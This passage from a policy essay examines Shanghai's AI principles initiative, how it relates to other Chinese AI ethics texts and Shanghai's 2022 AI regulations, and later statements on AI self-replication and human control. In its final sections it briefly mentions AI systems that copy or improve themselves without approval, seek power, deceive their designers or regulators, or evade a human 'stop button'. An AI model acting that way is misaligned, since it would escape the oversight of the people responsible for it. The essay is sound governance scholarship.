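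The national committee's principles address national concerns, including the upgrading of industries, the gap between regions and respect for each country's own way of governing AI. They also include "agile governance", meaning that the authorities should find and resolve problems quickly as the technology changes. Daly and colleagues thought this might be new, and pointed out that Chinese legislation can take so long that the technology changes before a law passes.

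The 2018 forum's theme of protecting humanity's future explains the choice of topics better than the fact that a city committee on AI security reissued the text. Such a committee would naturally concentrate on dangers such as military abuse, runaway machines and incompatible standards, but the 2018 text already included military abuse and self-replication, when no such committee existed.

The issuers were also more closely connected than their names suggest. The science ministry both supported the Beijing academy and set up the national committee, and Zeng served both projects. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were vice-chairs of the industry alliance, and TechNode lists all three among the endorsers of the Beijing principles. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, predicts that Chinese AI regulation will emerge from stakeholders with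 diverse interests. That is probably right about regulation, which has to burden somebody. General principles are much less of a burden on their signatories, so the same company could comfortably endorse several sets.

### Agreement or shared phrasing

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found considerable similarity between the national principles and two earlier Chinese documents, and found the national principles in line with international ones. *From What to How* called the Beijing principles remarkably similar to a framework it identified as common to European and OECD documents. The Chinese drafters must at least have agreed with foreign colleagues about which topics to cover, since official Chinese phrasing cannot explain a resemblance to European and OECD documents.

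Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that such agreement can be superficial. They compared the national principles with the requirements of a European Union expert group and found that similar words had different meanings. Privacy is their best example. They write that European privacy rules protect people from companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principle targets companies and malicious outsiders and leaves the state with full access to personal data. The reports of Shanghai's privacy principle would fit the narrower meaning, because they mention users and AI applications but no limit on the government.

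Some of their other evidence is weaker. They contrast a European demand that AI "must" be fair with a Chinese one to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Those softening words are in the English version that the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted, but New America's translation of the same sentence has no equivalent, so the contrast may come partly from the translation. They also describe the Chinese approach as concerned with what AI is doing, not with what it might become. That does not fit the national committee's clause on more advanced AI, and it fits Beijing's clause on superintelligence and Shanghai's on self-replication even less.

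Several of the documents also share official phrasing. The Beijing and national principles both invoke a "community of common destiny", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy. The Joint Pledge and the national principles both use the phrase "secure/safe and controllable", which New America connected to wider Chinese digital policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued an AI development plan that set a goal of new laws and ethical norms for AI by 2025. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) treats this plan as the country's AI strategy, and *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* presents the national and Beijing principles as following from it. An institution that wanted to please the central government therefore had a reason to publish principles and official language to use in them.

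Overlaps in detail are better evidence of agreement than shared slogans, which a drafter can add to almost any text. The Beijing and national texts both ask for ways to withdraw consent or data, and both warn against monopolies over data and platforms, a concern that the Joint Pledge partly repeats. These are practical proposals, and at least one person helped to write both the Beijing and national texts. The Shanghai Initiative can't be compared at this level of detail without its full wording. Its headings overlap with the other documents about as much as one would expect from any list of AI principles at the time.

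### What the order of dates shows

The initiative's July 2019 release came after the other three sets of principles. However, five of its eight points were already public in 2018, eight months before the Beijing principles, so the Shanghai drafters cannot have taken those five from any of the 2019 documents.

The other three headings (people-centredness, transparent supervision and open cooperation) could be later additions, and each has a counterpart in the Joint Pledge or the national principles. But He's article was short and may have left them out.

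The Shanghai initiative came first, but that does not show that it influenced the Beijing AI Principles or the national committee. All the drafters could read the 2017 plan and the foreign principles, and privacy and fairness were obvious topics by then. The best evidence of influence would be a distinctive idea from the initiative appearing in a later text, but its two most distinctive ideas, oversight of self-replication and restraint in military use, are missing from all four of the other 2019 documents.

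The 2018 text may not have been widely known even among specialists. Daly and colleagues finished their survey on 28 June 2019, four days before the Shanghai committee met. Their chapter on China covers the Beijing principles, the Joint Pledge and the national principles, but not the Shanghai initiative of September 2018. Li Hui, who co-wrote the survey, worked at a research institute in Shanghai and regularly helped draft Chinese government plans on AI.

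## What force the initiative had, and where its ideas appear later

The Shanghai Initiative was not legally binding. It has no known list of signatories, so outsiders could not easily hold anyone to it, even the experts who reportedly made a pledge in 2018.

The initiative had no inspector, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced no tests, reporting dates or penalties in its July 2019 notice. Some of the initiative's demands were specific enough to check. If a developer let an AI system rewrite its own code, for example, an inspector could have asked to see the risk assessment. "Prudence" in military use would have been much harder to check.

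A company that ignored the initiative therefore risked little more than its reputation. Reputation may still have mattered, because the Shanghai government sponsored the text and also supports AI companies with land, funding and contracts. A company hoping for such help had a reason to appear cooperative. There is no known case of the city using this support to enforce the principles.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

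By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and a review had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading. Principles help in medicine because of the institutions around them, and AI development lacks four of the things that make them work:

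1. common aims and fiduciary duties
2. a professional history with settled norms
3. proven methods for turning principles into practice
4. legal and professional accountability

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe one to their patients, whereas AI companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders. The Shanghai Initiative's phrase "putting people first" resembles a fiduciary duty, but no known wording specifies which people. A lending program, for example, affects the bank, its existing customers and new applicants, whose interests conflict. Self-improving AI is a harder case because it might put everyone at risk, and nobody in particular would be the developer's client.

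Mittelstadt pointed out that medicine often revised its norms after disasters, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable history, so they can agree on a word such as "fairness" while disagreeing deeply about what it means. The same is true of "abuse" in Shanghai's principle on peaceful use. One engineer could accept the principle and write target-recognition software, another could accept it and refuse, and no precedent would settle which of them was right. Computer worms offered a partial precedent for self-replication, but AI developers had no disaster of their own to learn from.

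The lack of methods is clearest in the clause on self-improvement. "Assess the risk" is a principle that somebody has to turn into a norm, such as assessing every project in which a system changes its own code, and then into a requirement that specifies the tests and the result that would stop the work. According to Mittelstadt, each step needs its own justification, because agreement on the principle does not extend to the details. For example, a laboratory could sincerely support risk assessment but reject every proposed test.

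Mittelstadt recommended case studies of working AI systems as a way to build up precedents. The 2019 release came with a worldwide call for practice cases, which could have supplied some. By this standard, the call was probably the most useful part of the launch, so it is more of a loss that it has no known results.

The lack of accountability is the most damaging of the four for the initiative. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The main professional associations for computing can expel a member, but that person can go on writing software. Mittelstadt cited a study in which one such association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. These studies did not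 cover Chinese AI companies, but the Shanghai committee had even less power to enforce its principles than a professional association, since it had no membership to expel anyone from.

### Can a non-binding text prepare the way for law?

One reply to Mittelstadt is that principles can be useful before anyone enforces them. They give legislators a list of topics and a shared vocabulary, and officials, experts and companies can use them to find out where they disagree while mistakes still do little harm. A city could hardly have written detailed rules for self-improving AI in 2018.

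Mittelstadt would count the approach based on principles as a success if a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics. He worried that companies' promises would give governments a reason not to legislate. Whether the approach succeeded therefore depends partly on whether binding rules followed the principles, and whether the principles contributed to them.

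National policy gives the reply some support. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces policy from general opinions on the ethics of science and technology in 2022 to trial measures for ethics review in 2023. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI. However, the 2023 measures and later rules on generative AI made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing the work they themselves want to carry out.

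In Shanghai, the best evidence for the reply is the commission's five-year plan for the AI industry, issued in December 2021. The plan lists the security committee and the initiative among the city's AI governance achievements up to 2020, and the next sentence says the city had been exploring local legislation on AI. The plan also describes laws, standards and supervision as still inadequate, and calls for a local law and for carrying out "industry initiatives".

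The city's officials clearly regarded the initiative and the planned law as part of the same effort. But the plan does not state that one led to the other, or that anyone used the initiative's text when drafting the law.

### What Shanghai's 2022 regulations turned into law

The law followed nine months later. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. Most of the 72 articles promote the industry, with measures on computing power, data, finance and recruitment. Most of the rules on harm are in seven articles in a chapter on governance and security.

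| Principle in the initiative | Closest provisions in the 2022 regulations | Duty on companies or other providers | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future orientation | Compliance review of high-risk products; nothing on self-improvement or self-replication | None specific to the principle | None specific to the principle |
| People-centredness | "Putting people first" as a general principle; alternatives to automated public services | Yes, for public services and employers | None named |
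| Clear responsibility | Encouragement of insurance | None on who pays for harm | None |
| Privacy protection | Ban on products that infringe privacy; safeguards for biometric identification | Yes | Cyberspace administration, for biometrics |
| Fair algorithms | Bans on discrimination and on unfair pricing by algorithm | Yes | None named |
| Transparent oversight | Official security inspections; voluntary reports on algorithms | Companies need not explain their algorithms | "Relevant departments" |
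| Peaceful use | Nothing | None | None |
| Open cooperation | City support for international exchange and technical standards | None | Market regulation department, for local standards |

Of the initiative's ideas, privacy and fairness are the best represented in later law. Article 67 prohibits price discrimination that infringes consumers' rights. This covers charging regular customers more, a practice that worried Shen Zhushi of Wenhui Daily in 2018. The article also prohibits discrimination against users because of ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief. It is far more precise than anything in the reports of the initiative, but it has gaps. For example, it might not cover a bank program that rejects applicants from certain districts, since place of residence is not on the list.

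Transparency remained mostly voluntary. Article 16 encourages companies whose algorithms affect the public interest to submit evaluation reports and to explain each algorithm's basic principle and purpose in language the public can understand. The explanation would help with the second of Shen's three "black box" problems, the public's lack of technical skill, but a company that treats its algorithm as a trade secret can decline.

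The regulations do not settle whether the owner or the developer of an autonomous machine is liable when it damages someone's property. They encourage insurers to offer AI policies, which might get the victim paid sooner, but a court would still have to decide liability under other law. None of the articles sets a fine, so the bans depend on other laws for most of their force. Article 65 also allows city departments to list minor offences that they will not punish.

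The regulations do not cover military use, which is unsurprising because a city can hardly govern the armed forces. The omission of self-improvement and self-replication is harder to explain, because the city's planners were already thinking about advanced AI. The 2021 plan predicted that algorithms might approach general intelligence by 2025.

Officials could still try to cover such systems under Article 65, which puts high-risk products and services on a list and subjects them to compliance review, with the procedures left to the city government. But a laboratory can let a system improve itself for months before it has any product to list. Article 9 would fit better, because it tells city departments to explore a "negative list" for AI research as well as applications, though the regulations do not specify what that list should contain.

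Article 41 goes in nearly the opposite direction by supporting the development of "machine self-learning systems". The phrase is probably a translation of the 2021 plan's term for automated machine learning, which is software that does part of the work of building AI models. Such software was a long way from an AI system redesigning itself, but it belongs to the same line of development, and the article supports it without requiring a risk assessment.

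The regulations name two expert committees, and neither is the security committee that issued the initiative. Article 7 provides for a committee to advise on strategy. Article 66 creates one on AI ethics, whose six tasks include drafting guidelines, advising government departments and assessing the risks of AI in areas such as health and public security. These tasks overlap with those of the security committee, so the city may have seen no need for both. The 2021 plan had also included a commitment to keep only the strategic committee running. There is no known later activity by the security committee.

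The reply to Mittelstadt is right that binding rules can follow voluntary principles, and Shanghai's promises did not prevent legislation. But that argument is a much weaker defence of this particular initiative. The clearest legal duties that followed concern privacy and fairness, which appeared in every comparable Chinese document of 2019. No legal duties followed from the two ideas that set the initiative apart, oversight of self-replication and restraint in military use. If the initiative had shaped the law, one would expect at least a trace of these ideas in it. Lawmakers more likely drew on concerns that were common in China by then, although the initiative may have helped slightly to keep those concerns on the city's agenda.

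### Self-improvement and self-replication in later texts

The closest later match to the Shanghai initiative's most unusual clause is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series on preventing catastrophe from AI. Its other red lines concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving the system's designers or regulators.

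The rule covers both self-replication and self-improvement, as the 2018 clause did, but assessment and oversight would not be enough to satisfy it. The system must be unable to copy or improve itself on its own, though it may do so if people both approve and help.

The statement also clears up an ambiguity in the Shanghai clause. It explicitly covers an AI system that creates new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid the rule by arguing that its agents were building a successor rather than improving themselves. But the word "assistance" is ambiguous. If agents do nearly all the research for the next model, and an engineer approves each stage and starts the computers, it is unclear whether the engineer has assisted enough to satisfy the rule.

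The scientists paid much more attention to enforcement. They proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. To get access to global markets, countries would need an international audit confirming that they met common standards. These measures would give inspectors something to check and create a penalty for breaches, but the statement was no more binding than the initiative, so they depended on governments acting on them.

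*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) is an account of the meeting published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI's Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The account does not mention the Shanghai initiative or anyone known to have served on its committee. The shared pair of ideas is therefore only a similarity, and both texts could easily have taken it from the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

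According to the organisers, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day were enthusiastic about the statement. The texts from Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the next two years do not repeat the statement's rule on self-improvement and self-replication.

The first was the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), released that July. It supports privacy, accountability and AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and it calls for "human decision-making and supervision" when AI helps to manage AI risks. These points resemble several of the initiative's principles. But the declaration begins with promoting AI and turns to safety in its second part. Lu Chuanying, an internet governance specialist in Shanghai, said in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024)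 that this order was rare among AI initiatives.

A year later the conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) posted in full. Its tenth point comes closer to the 2018 clause, calling for timely risk assessment, different controls for different levels of risk, and shared preparation for emergencies. But it names no dangerous process, so a government could follow it by assessing medical chatbots without ever examining systems that copy themselves. Neither the declaration nor the action plan mentions military AI.

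The China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, launched on the same day, has more practical detail. It builds on commitments from December 2024 by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind the 2019 Joint Pledge. According to the text on Secrss, companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, manage risks throughout development and use, and have specialists try to make a model misbehave before releasing or updating it. The organisers planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. Outsiders could therefore check much more than under the Shanghai initiative, but the text sets no penalty for companies that break their promises.

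The framework's sixth commitment, on frontier AI risks, concentrates on people abusing AI systems in high-risk situations, whereas self-replication is dangerous mainly because a system might act without anyone's instructions. Testing before release could also come too late, since a system able to copy itself might do so inside the laboratory. The commitment to manage risks throughout development would help with this if a company chose to include self-replication among those risks. The framework's drafters almost certainly knew about the Beijing red lines, since Bengio, Hinton and Yao all attended the session that launched the framework.

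Official statements in 2026 dealt more directly with loss of control. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told that year's conference that laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response should keep AI "always under human control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also quotes a passage on the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and its memo collects statements that suggest China would cooperate on them. The memo is selective, but the passages show that the subject had reached the highest level of Chinese politics.

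Human control is a broader aim than oversight of self-improvement and self-replication, which is only one way to pursue it. According to MIRI, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. Such a button could be useless against a system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries. Self-replication would therefore be an obvious thing for Xi's monitoring and early warning systems to detect, but neither man is quoted as singling it out.

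Most of the documented links between people lead to Beijing. Xue Lan, who chaired the national committee on AI governance in 2019, took part in the red lines meeting. By 2025, Xue, Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng were among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members launched the commitments framework. Zeng had also led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. According to MIRI, all three have expressed concern about the dangers of superhuman AI.

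The most prominent link to Shanghai is Li Qiang, who was the city's party secretary in 2019. As China's premier, he called for a global framework for AI governance at the 2025 conference. He could have had the initiative's principle of open cooperation in mind, but no known source connects his call to the initiative.
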